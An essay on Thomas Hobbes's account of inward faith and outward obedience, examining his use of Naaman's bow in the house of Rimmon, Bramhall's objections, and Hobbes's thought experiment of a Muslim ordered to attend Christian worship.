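# Inward Faith, Outward Obedience and Commands Against Salvation in Hobbes

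## How a subject can obey both God and the sovereign

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) was an English philosopher who argued that people can live in peace only under a sovereign, a person or assembly with the right to command and to judge for all of them. He extended that right to religion: the sovereign settles which books count as Scripture, what preachers may teach and how subjects worship in public. He also held that subjects owe the sovereign obedience in words and gestures, but that no command can control what they believe. A Christian might worry that if the sovereign orders something God forbids, he could lose eternal life by obeying.

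Hobbes worked on this problem for about thirty years, and parts of his answer changed. In *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic* (1640), which circulated in manuscript, he gave two chapters to Christians who appeal to God's law against the sovereign's. He returned to the argument in the final chapter of *De Cive* ("On the Citizen"), published in Latin in 1642, and treated it at greatest length in chapters 42 and 43 of *Leviathan*, written in English and published in 1651. In his Latin version of *Leviathan* (1668), he changed several passages on religion. He also wrote a reply to John Bramhall, an Anglican bishop who had attacked the English *Leviathan* in print, but it was not published until 1682, after Hobbes's death.

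### Rival claims to speak for God

Charles I was already in conflict with his Scottish subjects over the government of their church when Hobbes finished the *Elements*, and by the end of 1642 England was in civil war. Hobbes blamed that war on the opinion that King, Lords and Commons divided the sovereign's powers among them. He added that the quarrel began among men who disagreed in politics and passed to "dissenters about the liberty of religion". Some men excused their disobedience by claiming a new covenant with God, a claim that fits the Scottish National Covenant of 1638. Hobbes replied that nobody covenants with God except through someone who represents God's person, and that only the sovereign represents it.

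Hobbes worried that subjects would face competing penalties. A king can threaten death, but a priest or a preacher with a following can threaten damnation, and a subject who believes the preacher will fear him more than the king. If kings commanded one thing on pain of death and priests another on pain of damnation, Hobbes wrote in the *Elements*, "it would be impossible that peace and religion should stand together". The contenders he listed included the pope, several kinds of church synod, and Christians who relied on their own reading of Scripture. He thought the trouble was fairly recent, since the Jews had one law for religion and civil life, and among the Greeks and Romans the civil law regulated worship. It affected only those Christians who interpreted Scripture for themselves or followed interpreters whom the sovereign had not appointed.

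Fuller (1992), in *The Idea of Christianity in Hobbes's Leviathan*, argues that the religious questions of the Reformation run throughout *Leviathan*, and that dividing the book into political and theological halves is arbitrary. He is right where obedience is concerned, because Hobbes takes his main premise about religious commands from his theory of the state.

### Authorization

That premise is authorization, Hobbes's account of how one person's act can belong to another. In chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes begins with ordinary agents such as attorneys and deputies. He calls the agent the actor, and the person who owns the agent's words and deeds the author. Authority is the right to act that the author has given. An agreement the actor makes within his commission binds the author as if the author had made it himself. An author who limits the commission owns only what the actor does within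 it, while one who gives it "without stint" owns everything the actor does.

Chapter 17 applies this to a whole people. A crowd has no single will and can act as one only if one person or assembly represents it. So each member agrees with every other, in roughly these words: I authorize this man, or this assembly, and give up to him my right of governing myself, on condition that you do the same. The subjects make this agreement with one another. The sovereign promises them nothing and so cannot break a promise to them. Anyone who voted against the majority's choice must accept it or stay in the condition of war, where others may destroy him without injustice.

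Hobbes holds that each subject is the author of whatever the sovereign does, so a subject who accuses the sovereign of injustice accuses himself. The sovereign can still do wrong. When King David had the innocent Uriah killed, he broke the law of nature and sinned against God, but in Hobbes's view he did Uriah no injury, because Uriah had given him the right to do as he pleased. Hobbes adds that since people act on their opinions, the sovereign must judge which doctrines endanger peace, who may speak to crowds and which books may be published.

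Authorization makes the sovereign's acts the subject's own, but it does not by itself settle who is responsible for an act that the sovereign orders and a subject performs. Hobbes says in chapter 16 that if an actor who has covenanted to obey the author breaks the law of nature at the author's command, the breach is the author's. But that rule applies when the author commands the actor, and the founding agreement makes the subjects authors and the sovereign their actor. Hobbes therefore needs a further argument to hold the sovereign responsible for what a subject does on his command.

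In chapter 21 Hobbes sets out a few exceptions to the unlimited commission. He calls them the true liberties of subjects, the things a subject may refuse to do without injustice even if the sovereign commands them. A subject may refuse to kill, wound or maim himself, to go without food, air or medicine, to submit to assault, or to confess a crime without assurance of pardon, because no one can covenant not to defend himself. He may also refuse to kill someone else or to carry out a dangerous or dishonourable order, unless his refusal would defeat the purpose for which people set up the sovereign. He may not fight the sovereign's forces to defend another person.

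Hobbes does not include conscience or salvation among these liberties. Eternal death is worse than ordinary death, but he discusses it elsewhere, with a different argument, rather than under self-defence.

### Faith and profession

Hobbes denies that even a surrender of judgment on this scale includes belief. He draws the distinction most clearly in *De Cive*, chapter 18, article 4, where he sorts the ways a person can grant that a proposition is true. A person can grant it without inwardly accepting it. He may suppose it for a while to examine what follows from it, concede it out of civility or love of peace, or affirm it by outward signs for fear of the law, which Hobbes calls profession.

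Hobbes distinguishes kinds of inward assent by a person's reason for taking a proposition to be true. If the reason is a clear grasp of what the words mean, the assent is knowledge, as when someone sees that two and three make five. If the meaning of the words is unsettled and the person must rely on his own reckoning, the assent is opinion. If the reason is trust in a speaker whom the hearer thinks too learned to be mistaken and without any motive to deceive, the assent is faith. Hobbes compares knowledge to chewing food and faith to swallowing it whole. He says that someone who tries to demonstrate the mysteries of religion is like a patient who chews bitter pills and then vomits them up. Faith always includes inward assent, but a person can profess a proposition without believing it, and Hobbes classes profession as a form of obedience.

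By this definition, no sovereign can order faith, because faith depends on the hearer's estimate of the speaker, and an order gives him no reason to think better of anyone. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes traces Christian belief in the Bible to parents at home and pastors in church, and ultimately to God, who gives faith to some hearers and not to others. He compares this to a school where one master teaches many pupils and only some learn.

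To the objection that a king might forbid his subjects to believe in Christ, Hobbes answers that the ban would have no effect, because "belief and unbelief never follow men's commands". Neither rewards nor threats of torture can give faith or take it away. In *Hobbes and Religious Freedom*, the philosopher Jolley (2022) describes this in modern terms as a rejection of doxastic voluntarism, the view that belief is under the control of the will. Jolley remarks that it would be absurd to offer someone a million dollars for coming to believe in the Trinity. He concludes that subjects cannot have agreed, in their founding covenant, to believe whatever the sovereign tells them.

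In the *Elements* Hobbes adds that human law is meant to oblige actions and not the conscience, because only God knows the heart. Until a thought is expressed in speech or some other act, nobody else can tell whether a subject has kept a law about it, so such a law would have no effect. This argument gives subjects limited protection, because it would not restrain a ruler who found a way to discover beliefs, and it treats speech as an action, which the law may govern.

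A sceptic can still doubt that belief lies beyond the sovereign's power. Hobbes observes that nearly everyone in Christian countries believes the Bible, or at least professes to, while hardly anyone elsewhere does. He explains that people learn this belief from infancy, and in his commonwealth the sovereign controls the teachers and the books. Jolley allows that the will may control belief indirectly, a position that Jonas Proast defended against John Locke in their dispute over toleration. A generation of schooling might change what people believe, so Hobbes establishes only that an order or a threat will not change the mind of an adult who already believes otherwise. That is enough for the present problem, which is what a subject should do when a command arrives.

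Bramhall thought the theory produced contradictions. If every sovereign is the supreme interpreter of Scripture in his own country, and two sovereigns interpret a text differently, the same doctrine will be both true and false. Jolley gives the example of transubstantiation, the doctrine that the bread of the mass becomes Christ's body, which the French sovereign would affirm and the English sovereign would deny. Hobbes replied that an interpretation can come from a just authority and still be untrue, and that "to obey is one thing, to believe is another".

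That leaves a puzzle, because an author owns his actor's words, so a subject owns the sovereign's interpretation even if he doesn't believe it. Jolley compares the subject to a client who authorizes his attorney's brief without believing it, because the law in it is too abstruse for him to follow. This is a little easier than the case of a subject who understands the sovereign's doctrine and thinks it false. But a client who disagreed with his attorney's argument would still have to accept that he had made it through her, so Jolley's reply probably works in the harder case too.

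### The test of eternal death

The sovereign cannot control belief, so his commands concern only what subjects say and do. Some of those commands might still endanger their souls. At the opening of chapter 43, Hobbes says that anyone who receives two contrary commands and knows that one is God's ought to obey that one, even against his lawful sovereign or his father. It is hard to know which commands are God's, however, because God now speaks through Scripture, which people understand differently, and those who command in God's name may be pursuing their own ends. In *De Cive*, Hobbes pictures subjects steering between temporal and spiritual death as if between Scylla and Charybdis, and often running into both.

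Hobbes argues that a subject should ask of each command whether he can obey it without losing eternal life, rather than whether it agrees with every part of God's word. If he can, it is unjust not to obey, and St Paul's instructions that servants and children should obey in all things apply. If he cannot, "it were madness to obey it", and Christ's advice not to fear those who kill the body but cannot kill the soul applies. The test is nearly the same in *De Cive* (1642) and *Leviathan* (1651). In the earlier *Elements*, Hobbes had started from disobedience, asking why anyone would risk death by displeasing a superior if not for fear of eternal death.

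Hobbes calls disobedience unjust when salvation is not at stake, by which he means that it breaches a covenant, but when salvation is at stake he calls obedience mad, which is a judgment about prudence. He does not say in this passage that a subject who refuses acts justly or has the kind of liberty described in chapter 21. Nor does he say whether a subject who is mistaken about what would damn him may rely on the test.

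### Faith, obedience and the one necessary article

What salvation requires determines how often the test permits refusal. Hobbes says it requires faith in Christ and obedience to laws. Perfect obedience alone would be enough, but nobody has achieved it, since everyone shares in Adam's disobedience and has added their own. People therefore need pardon for the past, which God gives to those who have faith. In *De Cive*, Hobbes explains the two roles with a legal comparison. Obedience makes a person just and so capable of pardon, and faith then justifies him in the way a judge does by acquitting a defendant.

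Hobbes holds that God accepts a serious endeavour to obey in place of the deed, so he treats obedience, repentance, charity and righteousness as names for the same thing. In Hobbes's reading, Christ made no new laws but counselled people to keep the ones they already had, which were the laws of nature and the laws of their sovereigns. Other precepts of the Bible become law only where the sovereign has made them so. The chief law of nature is that people should keep their promises, and subjects have promised to obey the sovereign. Obeying the sovereign is therefore part of the obedience that salvation requires along with faith. A subject who disobeys out of fear for his soul endangers it, unless the command threatens his faith.

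Hobbes reduces the faith needed for salvation to a single belief, that Jesus is the Christ. By "Christ" he means the king whom God had promised through the prophets, who would reign forever and restore the eternal life that Adam lost.

Hobbes argues from scripture, in much the same way in all three works. In *Leviathan* he starts from the purpose of the Gospels. Matthew traces Jesus's descent from David, tells how the Magi came to worship a king of the Jews, and reports that title on the cross. John says outright that he wrote so that readers might believe Jesus to be the Christ. The apostles preached the same thing, and their accusers in Thessalonica charged them with proclaiming "another king, one Jesus". Hobbes then appeals to passages that present faith as easy. Christ called his yoke easy and spoke of little children who believed in him. The thief on the cross asked only that Jesus remember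 him in his kingdom. Paul became a great teacher of the church very suddenly, and Hobbes suggests he may never have thought of purgatory or transubstantiation. Hobbes argues that if salvation required inward assent to every disputed doctrine, nothing would be so hard as being a Christian.

Hobbes takes some biblical texts as direct statements that the only belief necessary for salvation is that Jesus is the Christ. When Jesus asks Martha whether she believes in him, she answers that she believes he is the Christ, and Hobbes concludes that believing in Jesus and believing he is the Christ are the same. In the book of Acts, an Ethiopian eunuch asks for baptism, and his confession that Jesus Christ is the Son of God is sufficient for it. Paul calls Jesus Christ the only foundation, on which some teachers build in gold and others in hay and stubble. Fire will destroy the bad work, but the builder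 will be saved. Hobbes relies heavily on this passage because it allows a person to hold false doctrines and still be saved.

The inferences are not equally strong. The Gospels may aim at establishing one belief without making every other belief optional, and the maxim that "more than sufficient is not necessary" helps only if verses such as John's state a sufficient condition. In a note to *De Cive*, Hobbes admitted that the claim was "somewhat new" and might displease divines, but he explained that the article contains more than it seems to. Whoever believes that Jesus is the Christ, he argued, also believes that he is the Son of God the creator, that he rose again (for otherwise he could not reign), and that he will judge the dead. Hobbes claimed that those few words contain the whole Apostles' Creed. In *Leviathan*, he adds that a believer implicitly holds even the consequences he lacks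 the skill to draw.

The explanation makes the article more respectable but less definite. In the *Elements*, Hobbes counted the immortality of the soul as part of the article, since without it no one could believe Christ to be a saviour. By 1651 he was arguing that Scripture does not teach a naturally immortal soul and that the dead will live again only through resurrection. If Hobbes himself could change his view of what the article contains within about a decade, two sincere Christians may well disagree about it. A command that seems harmless to one may then look to the other like an order to deny Christ.

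### Why a Christian sovereign's laws cannot conflict with God's

Hobbes concludes that obeying God and obeying the law do not conflict under a Christian sovereign. Such a sovereign allows the belief that Jesus is the Christ, which is all the faith that salvation requires. He also demands obedience to the civil laws, which include the laws of nature, and these are God's laws. A subject who obeys him therefore meets both conditions for salvation, faith and obedience. If the sovereign's church also commands subjects to profess further doctrines, they must do so as part of their obedience, but according to *De Cive* they can be saved without inwardly believing those doctrines. Hobbes points out in the *Elements* that when St Peter told the council at Jerusalem that he must obey God rather than men, the council had forbidden him to preach Christ, so Christians cannot use his answer against governors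 who command them to preach Christ.

Suppose that a Christian king draws false conclusions from the article that Jesus is the Christ and orders his clergy to teach them. Hobbes argues from Paul's image of the builders that if God saves the man who builds in hay and stubble, he will more surely save someone who teaches error at his king's command, and still more surely a subject who only believes his lawful teacher. If a subject protests that the king has erred, Hobbes asks who is to judge. The subject would be judging a matter of his own obedience, and a pope or an apostle could also err, since Paul once opposed Peter to his face. For Hobbes, the sovereign's judgment prevails because subjects have agreed to accept it, and he does not claim that the sovereign judges better than anyone else.

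In the *Elements* Hobbes applies the argument to conscience, which he defines as a person's settled judgment and opinion. When someone has transferred his right of judging to another, whatever the other commands is "no less his judgment" than the other's. A subject who obeys against his own opinion therefore still follows conscience, though not his private conscience, and an act against private conscience is a sin only where the law has left him free. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that belief does not follow commands. Two parties to a lawsuit can promise to abide by an arbitrator's decision, but the promise does not give them the arbitrator's opinion. If conscience is settled opinion, a subject who transfers his right of judging seems to keep the conscience he already had.

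The proof also depends on the sovereign being a Christian. In *De Cive*, Hobbes secures this partly by definition, since rulers who ordered their subjects to deny Christ would by that order profess themselves not to be Christians. A subject given such an order therefore lives under an infidel sovereign, and Hobbes changed his mind about what that subject should do. In 1640 he thought that a Christian who laid down his life without resistance, rather than obey, had done enough to fulfil his duty. In 1642 he advised martyrdom, again without resistance. By 1651 he held that a Christian may obey, keep his faith inwardly, and stay out of danger. Jolley, following the Hobbes scholar A. P. Martinich, notes the difference between the last two positions.

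In *Leviathan* (1651), salvation requires one belief, which no sovereign can remove, and obedience, which includes obedience to the sovereign. If denying Christ aloud is only one more outward act, it is difficult to name a command that would damn a believing subject who obeyed it. Yet Hobbes still says it would be madness to obey such a command, which leaves it unclear what a subject should refuse to do.

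## Naaman in the house of Rimmon

In *Leviathan* Hobbes says that a Christian is free to obey an order to deny Christ aloud, although if any command could damn a believing subject who obeyed it, this would seem to be the one. He relies on a story from the second book of Kings. Naaman, who commands the army of the king of Syria, has leprosy and travels to Israel to see the prophet Elisha. Elisha tells him to wash seven times in the Jordan, which cures him. Naaman returns to Elisha with all his company, declares that there is no God in all the earth except in Israel, and offers a present, which Elisha refuses. Naaman then asks for as much of Israel's earth as two mules can carry, because from now on he will sacrifice only to the Lord.

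When his master the king worships in the house of Rimmon, a Syrian god, the king leans on Naaman's hand and Naaman bows too. This troubles Naaman, and he asks twice in one verse (2 Kings 5:18) that the Lord pardon him "in this thing". Elisha says only "Go in peace", and Naaman sets off home.

### The argument in *Leviathan*

Hobbes takes up the story in chapter 42, where he argues that the clergy have no power to command anyone. Peter and Paul told Christians to obey their pagan rulers, so no minister can release subjects from obeying a king. Hobbes says that a ban on belief would have no effect. An objector then asks what follows if a lawful prince orders his subjects to say aloud that they do not believe. Hobbes answers in four steps.

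1. Profession with the tongue is "but an external thing", a gesture like any other by which a subject signifies obedience.
2. Naaman believed in his heart, although Hobbes concedes that his bow before the idol amounted to a spoken denial of the true God.
3. Elisha approved, since he told Naaman to go in peace, and a Christian who holds firmly to his faith has the same liberty.
4. When a subject acts under compulsion, out of obedience to his sovereign, and follows the laws of his country rather than his own mind, "that action is not his, but his sovereign's". The governor and the law therefore deny Christ, and the subject does not.

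Hobbes needs the last step to answer an objection he raises himself from Matthew 10:33, where Christ says he will deny before his Father whoever denies him before men. Hobbes also challenges his critics to say whether a Muslim should die rather than obey an order to attend a Christian service.

The passage contains two separate arguments. One is that Elisha gave Naaman permission to bow, which would allow the bow even if it was Naaman's own act. The other is that the bow was the king's act, in which case Naaman didn't need a prophet's permission.

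Hobbes returns to Naaman in chapter 43, where he discusses Christians who live under an infidel sovereign. Christians who resist such a ruler sin against the law of nature. But their faith is inward and nobody can see it, so Hobbes allows them "the license that Naaman had" and does not require them to run any risk for it. Those who do endanger themselves should look for their reward in heaven and not complain of their sovereign, much less make war on him. Hobbes asks what infidel king would be so unreasonable as to persecute a subject who expects to obey Christ after the present world has burnt and thinks himself bound to obey the king until then.

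This version leaves out the claim that the act is the sovereign's and depends only on the invisibility of faith. It also extends Elisha's answer to one man to all Christians under infidel rule. It fits badly with the test at the start of the same chapter, which makes it unjust to refuse a command that one can obey without losing eternal life. If every Christian subject has Naaman's licence, none of them would lose eternal life by denying Christ on command, so a Christian who refused would be breaking his covenant. Yet Hobbes tells him to expect a reward. He may mean that a licence leaves a person free either to obey or to refuse. If so, a Christian may justly refuse this command on religious grounds, but the true liberties of subjects in chapter 21 do not include such a right.

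### Earlier quarrels about conformity

People had been arguing over Naaman for a century before *Leviathan*. In the 1540s many French people with Protestant opinions still attended Mass, because they could be killed for dissenting openly. John Calvin, the reformer who led the church in Geneva, attacked them in tracts of 1543 and 1544 and mocked them as Nicodemites, after Nicodemus, who visited Jesus by night. They also cited Naaman in their defence. Calvin held that God claims the body as well as the soul, so a believer who kneels before what he considers an idol dishonours God, whatever he is thinking.

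English Catholics faced the same question after 1559, when Elizabeth I's Act of Uniformity required everyone to attend the parish church. Some went, and some priests defended them by saying they were only obeying the queen. In a 1580 pamphlet, the Jesuit Robert Persons told them to stay away, because attendance was a public sign of belonging to the queen's church. Writers cited Naaman in this debate too, and even strict ones tended to allow that a courtier might accompany the queen to chapel in the course of his duties, as Naaman had accompanied his king.

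Both disputes were largely about what an outward act signified, so the defence that attendance showed only civil obedience was available long before Hobbes. He went further by denying that the act belonged to the person who performed it.

### What Elisha allowed

Hobbes's quotations from the Bible need checking. Somos (2014), in *Varieties of secularisation in English and Dutch public and international law*, counts at least 228 idiosyncratic readings in the third part of *Leviathan*. He shows that Hobbes sometimes reworded a verse without saying so, as when a warning in Deuteronomy against turning away from God became a warning against "revolt". With Naaman, Hobbes stays close to the Authorised Version of 1611, but he begins partway through verse 17 and leaves out Naaman's request for earth. "This the Prophet approved" is Hobbes's own comment on Elisha's words.

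English readers could find a different interpretation in the Geneva Bible of 1560, which English Protestant exiles translated and annotated. Its marginal note explains that the prophet did not approve of Naaman's act and was only bidding him farewell in the usual way. Somos finds that Hobbes borrowed from the Geneva version more often than from the Authorised Version, so Hobbes may well have known the note he was contradicting.

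A Scottish minister later made the same objection against Hobbes by name in the preface to *Heaven upon Earth*, a collection of 22 sermons on conscience by the Glasgow minister James Durham. Durham died in 1658 and probably did not write the preface. A catalogue record dates the Edinburgh printing to 1685 and lists a "J. C" beside Durham. In the modern edition, *Collected Sermons of James Durham* (2017), the preface is addressed to the readers and the inhabitants of Glasgow. J. C. is very likely John Carstares, a Glasgow minister who saw several of Durham's books into print. The objection therefore probably dates from about 1685, six years after Hobbes's death.

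In the preface to Durham's sermons, J. C. calls Hobbes's reading a great and gross mistake. He says that Elisha gave no particular answer to Naaman's request. Elisha wished Naaman well and asked God's blessing on him, but not on the bowing. J. C. adds that Hobbes himself admits Naaman in effect denied the true God by bowing, and concludes that Elisha must have known it was a sin and could not have approved it.

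The words "Go in peace" do not settle this by themselves. In Exodus, Moses asks his father-in-law Jethro for leave to return to Egypt, and Jethro replies only "Go in peace", which plainly grants the request. In 1 Samuel, the priest Eli says the same words to Hannah and adds a wish that God will grant her petition, so there the phrase alone does not seem to grant anything.

The rest of Naaman's chapter helps Hobbes. Elisha's servant Gehazi runs after Naaman and lies to him to get some of the presents, and Elisha confronts Gehazi and afflicts him with leprosy. We might expect a prophet who punished that lie so severely to object when a new convert announced that he meant to commit idolatry. J. C. does not explain why Elisha didn't. Still, a prophet may be patient with a convert on his first day without approving of his plans.

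J. C. reports that some learned men had another solution. They thought Naaman was asking forgiveness for bowing in the past and did not intend to do it again. The context is evidence against this. Naaman has just promised what he will do "henceforth", and "in this thing" reads like an exception to that promise. And if he were asking pardon for a lifetime of idolatry in Syria, it would be odd to mention only bowing while he held up his king, and not the sacrifices.

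Suppose, then, that Naaman is asking about the future. People ask pardon for faults, so his request seems to concede that bowing is a sin, and the most Elisha could have granted is forgiveness. Hobbes nevertheless calls the answer a permission, and his account of salvation gives him some support. He holds that God pardons those who repent, meaning those who seriously endeavour to obey. Naaman expects to bow whenever the king goes to worship, and nobody can repent of something he fully intends to keep doing. So if Elisha's answer settled Naaman's conscience about the bowing, it was in effect a permission, and otherwise it left his question unanswered.

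Even if Elisha did give permission, it might have been for Naaman alone. In *An Answer to a Book Published by Dr. Bramhall*, Hobbes insists that Elisha spoke for God: "Did not Elisha say it from God?" But later in the same book, when Bramhall cites prophets who opposed kings, Hobbes replies of Samuel, Saul and David that such transactions "are supernatural, and oblige not to imitation". Hobbes could say that an example may permit what it does not oblige anyone to do, but he would then have to explain why the prophets' example does not also permit others to defy kings.

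### How much a bow resembles a denial

Naaman's situation differs from the one the objector described. Nobody ordered him to say that he did not believe in the God of Israel, and the chapter contains no threat from the king. Bowing was part of his job, and he may have had little physical choice, since the king was leaning on his hand. He had also announced his conversion to his whole company, and he meant to sacrifice to the Lord in Syria. He is a poor model for a Christian who hides his faith, let alone one who denies it aloud.

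Hobbes extends Naaman's case from bowing to spoken denial by treating both as outward signs of obedience. This is partly right, because what onlookers learn from a gesture depends on what they already know. If everyone knows that the law requires a bow, they learn from it that the man obeys the law and hardly anything about his opinion of Rimmon. Words extracted under a known threat are also poor evidence of what the speaker thinks. But a sentence has a meaning of its own, and "I do not believe in Christ" is false when a believer says it, whereas a bow can be a courtesy. J. C. objected that if people may swear one thing and resolve another, nobody could rely on oaths or contracts. Hobbes could also have avoided J. C.'s best argument by saying that the bow denied nothing, since Naaman performed it as a servant of the king. Instead he conceded that it was a denial in effect, presumably because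 he wanted the case to cover spoken denials too.

Jolley thinks that Hobbes can be so relaxed because he regards genuine worship as only inward belief. On this view a Christian who bows to an idol has not failed to worship God, and no sovereign can prevent anyone from worshipping as he sees fit. Jolley takes the idea from Bramhall, who remarked that Hobbes seemed to think there was no divine worship but internal. The interpretation fits chapter 43, where faith is safe because it is invisible. It is harder to square with the *Answer*, where Hobbes says that he had made sacrifices, which are outward acts, a part of natural divine worship. Naaman also promised to change his outward worship and asked about one exception. If outward acts could never count as worship or as its betrayal, Hobbes would have had no reason to argue that the act of bowing belonged to someone else.

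### Whose act is it?

That claim is the least explained part of the passage. Authorization does not support it, because authorization makes subjects the owners of the sovereign's actions, not the reverse. Authorization could even make matters worse for Naaman. If the denial of Christ is the governor's act, and each subject is the author of whatever the governor does, then every subject owns the denial, including those who have never entered a temple.

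Hobbes could reply that owning an act does not mean sharing the guilt for it, since Uriah owned David's act and only David sinned by it. But if ownership does not determine guilt in that case, it is unclear why Naaman should be free of guilt because the king owns his act of bowing.

Chapter 27 of *Leviathan*, on crimes and excuses, offers better support. Hobbes says there that a person who breaks an earlier law at the sovereign's command is wholly excused. As the author of the deed, the sovereign ought not to condemn it, and nobody else can justly punish what the sovereign cannot justly condemn. But Hobbes adds that another's authority does not excuse the doer when the deed injures a third person, because then the author and the doer are both criminals. If denying Christ wrongs anyone, it wrongs God, who did not give the order. If this rule applies to Naaman, the king's command would protect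 him from the king's judges, but he would still have to answer to God.

Compulsion also fails to explain why Hobbes says the bow is not the subject's own act. Hobbes holds that people act freely when they act out of fear, and his example is a man who very willingly throws his goods into the sea to keep his ship from sinking. A subject who bows because he fears the king has likewise chosen to bow. Fear can still excuse him. Chapter 27 says that the terror of present death totally excuses someone who breaks the law, since no law can oblige a man to abandon his own preservation. But excusing a man for an act assumes that the act was his, which Hobbes denies here.

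Hobbes had made his best case for the claim nine years before, in *De Cive*, chapter 12, where he argued that a subject may do what he considers another person's sin without sinning himself, provided that the person who orders it has the right to command him. A soldier who fights at his prince's command in a war he thinks unjust does nothing unjust, because the prince has the right to decide whether to fight and the soldier only carries out that decision. Hobbes probably has something similar in mind when he says that Naaman acts by the laws of his country and not by his own mind. The king has decided that the court will honour Rimmon, and Naaman's bow expresses the king's decision.

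I think this is the strongest version of the argument, and it works tolerably well for an attendant at a ceremony. It works less well for a spoken denial. A war is unjust because of the prince's cause, which a common soldier may be unable to judge. A believer who is told to say that he does not believe knows that the statement is false, and the warning in Matthew is addressed to the person who makes the denial. Hobbes does not always treat commanded acts as belonging only to the commander. In chapter 21 he lets subjects refuse a dishonourable order in some circumstances, and an order could hardly dishonour the man who carried it out if the act were wholly the sovereign's. Naaman also speaks of the bow as his own. He says "I bow myself" and asks pardon for himself, which would be unnecessary if the act were only the king's.

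### Bramhall's charge

Bramhall charged that Hobbes allows every man whose lawful sovereign commands it "to deny Christ with his tongue before men". Hobbes answered, "I allow it in some Cases, and to some men", and said that Bramhall knew this but would not mention it. He complained that Bramhall had quoted the conclusion without its proofs because the bare words would shock readers and because Bramhall could not answer the proofs.

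Hobbes then repeats the story of Naaman and asks whether the prophet's answer did not give him permission. He asks whether Peter and Paul, who told Christians to obey heathen princes, meant them to lose their lives for disobedience or to save both their lives and their faith by denying it only in speech. He grants that such a denial may harm the power of the Church, but says it can't harm the soul of a man who has not undertaken to preach. He also cites a canon from about the time of the Council of Nicaea (325) that required Christians who had been seduced, without terror, into denying Christ to do many years' penance before returning to communion. Hobbes supposes that the Church would have been more merciful to people who gave way to threats of torture and death.

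Even greater leniency would still treat denial as a fault, so the canon supports leniency but not a right to deny. Hobbes's other evidence about the early Church does not help his case much either. In his history of heresy, also printed in the 1682 volume and reproduced by Linguistic DNA, a research project on early printed English, he reports that a council at Carthage refused to readmit Christians who had denied the faith under persecution unless they were baptized again. He adds that the Church later condemned this decree, but by his account it did so because the decree required a second baptism.

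Bramhall cited no texts here, so Hobbes supplied three for him: Peter weeping after he denied Christ, the apostles' declaration that they ought to obey God rather than men, and Luke 12:9, Luke's version of the warning in Matthew. He answered them all by saying that these men had undertaken to preach, and that Christ's warning was for disciples who held that office. This was a new answer to the warning. In *Leviathan* he had said that the sovereign, not the subject, does the denying, and he did not repeat that claim anywhere in this exchange. He could hardly have combined the two answers, because if a compelled denial is the sovereign's act, a preacher's compelled denial should be too.

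The new answer has some support in the text, since Matthew 10 is Christ's speech to the twelve apostles when he sends them out. But the advice not to fear those who kill the body comes from verse 28 of the same speech, and in chapter 43 Hobbes applies it to any subject whose salvation is at stake. He would need a reason to apply verse 28 to everyone and verse 33 only to preachers.

Hobbes's language has also changed. He compares the case to Cicero's, whom the Roman Senate wanted to send to negotiate with Mark Antony. If the senators had forced Cicero to go, Hobbes says, and terror had made him turn enemy to them, he would "in equity" have been excusable. Hobbes also quotes his own remark from *Leviathan* that an unlearned man who worships before an idol to save his life does well, but would do better if he had the courage to die instead. This position is easier to defend than the claim that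 the subject has not denied Christ at all, because a frightened man may be forgiven for what he did. But it abandons the strongest part of what Hobbes said in chapter 42.

Hobbes is right about the word "every". Chapter 45 of *Leviathan* forbids a pastor to do what it allows an unlearned man, and Bramhall should have said so. But by Hobbes's own page references, that passage comes 91 pages after the one Bramhall was attacking, which refers only to "a Christian". Hobbes never lists the cases in which he allows denial. The passage in chapter 45 and much of the reply concern people who face death, but chapter 43 sets no such condition, and the Bible mentions no threat to Naaman. Under the reply, nearly all Christians therefore still have the permission that had shocked Bramhall. Bramhall gave no reason in this passage for thinking the permission wrong.

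Later in the *Answer* Hobbes says that Christians should obey the civil laws of infidels while keeping their faith in their hearts, and he calls this "an obedience easily performed". But when he promised not to say anything the Church of England forbade him to say in matters of faith, he made one exception, "That Jesus Christ the Son of God dyed for my sins". He was a layman who had never undertaken to preach, so by his own argument he could have kept quiet about that too.

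## A Muslim ordered to attend Christian worship

Hobbes expected some Christians to call his treatment of Naaman unchristian. In chapter 42 of *Leviathan*, he asks them to imagine a subject of a Christian state who is a Muslim in his heart, and whose sovereign orders him, on pain of death, to attend a church service. He then asks whether they think this man has a duty in conscience to die rather than obey his lawful prince.

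Hobbes argues that the critic's position fails whichever answer he gives. If the Muslim ought to die, the critic permits every subject to defy his ruler for the sake of his religion, whether it is "true or false". If the Muslim ought to obey, the critic claims a liberty for himself that he denies to someone else. Hobbes says this breaks both the law of nature and Christ's rule that people should treat others as they want to be treated. His second law of nature, given earlier in chapter 14, similarly requires each person to be content with as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself.

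Such a command was unlikely. Hobbes remarks in chapter 44 that states under the pope's power tolerated Jews and Turks who did not offend the civil power, but put to death Christians who were not of the Roman religion. He probably chose a Muslim because his readers thought Islam false and would be tempted to say that the man should go to church.

### An answer between dying and obeying

Hobbes allows only two answers, that the Muslim must attend or that he must die rather than attend. A third is that he may attend but is also free to stay away and take the consequences. A critic who denies that the Muslim must die is therefore committed only to saying that he may attend. Likewise, a critic who thinks that a subject may refuse a command need not hold that he ought to die rather than obey.

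Hobbes gives this kind of answer in chapter 43, where he says Christians under an infidel king need not endanger themselves for their faith but can expect a reward in heaven if they do. Muslims had a similar answer in the Qur'an (16:106), which exempts from God's anger a believer who renounces the faith under compulsion while his heart remains firm in it. In 1504 a North African jurist told Muslims in Spain, whom the Crown had forced to convert, that they could go through the motions of Catholic worship while inwardly directing their prayers elsewhere. Other jurists thought Muslims under Christian rule should emigrate.

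This answer damages Hobbes's position less than it first seems to. His critics objected that he permitted Christians to deny Christ on command, but a critic who grants that the Muslim may attend church to save his life has reason, by the golden rule, to allow the Christian a similar liberty. Hobbes claimed only a liberty when he compared the Christian to Naaman. The answer does more damage to the test of eternal death in chapter 43, because a man who is free to refuse does nothing unjust by refusing. That test was already hard to reconcile with Naaman's licence.

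### Refusing and bearing the penalty

A stricter critic may insist, without thinking Islam true, that the Muslim has a duty to refuse. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas held that belief in Christ is good in itself, but that a person whose reason presents it to him as evil does wrong by embracing it. On this view, a Muslim who thinks that God forbids him to attend should stay away, although he is mistaken. Hobbes rejected the principle that it is a sin to act against one's conscience. In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, he lists it among the doctrines that weaken a commonwealth, because it makes each man the judge of good and evil.

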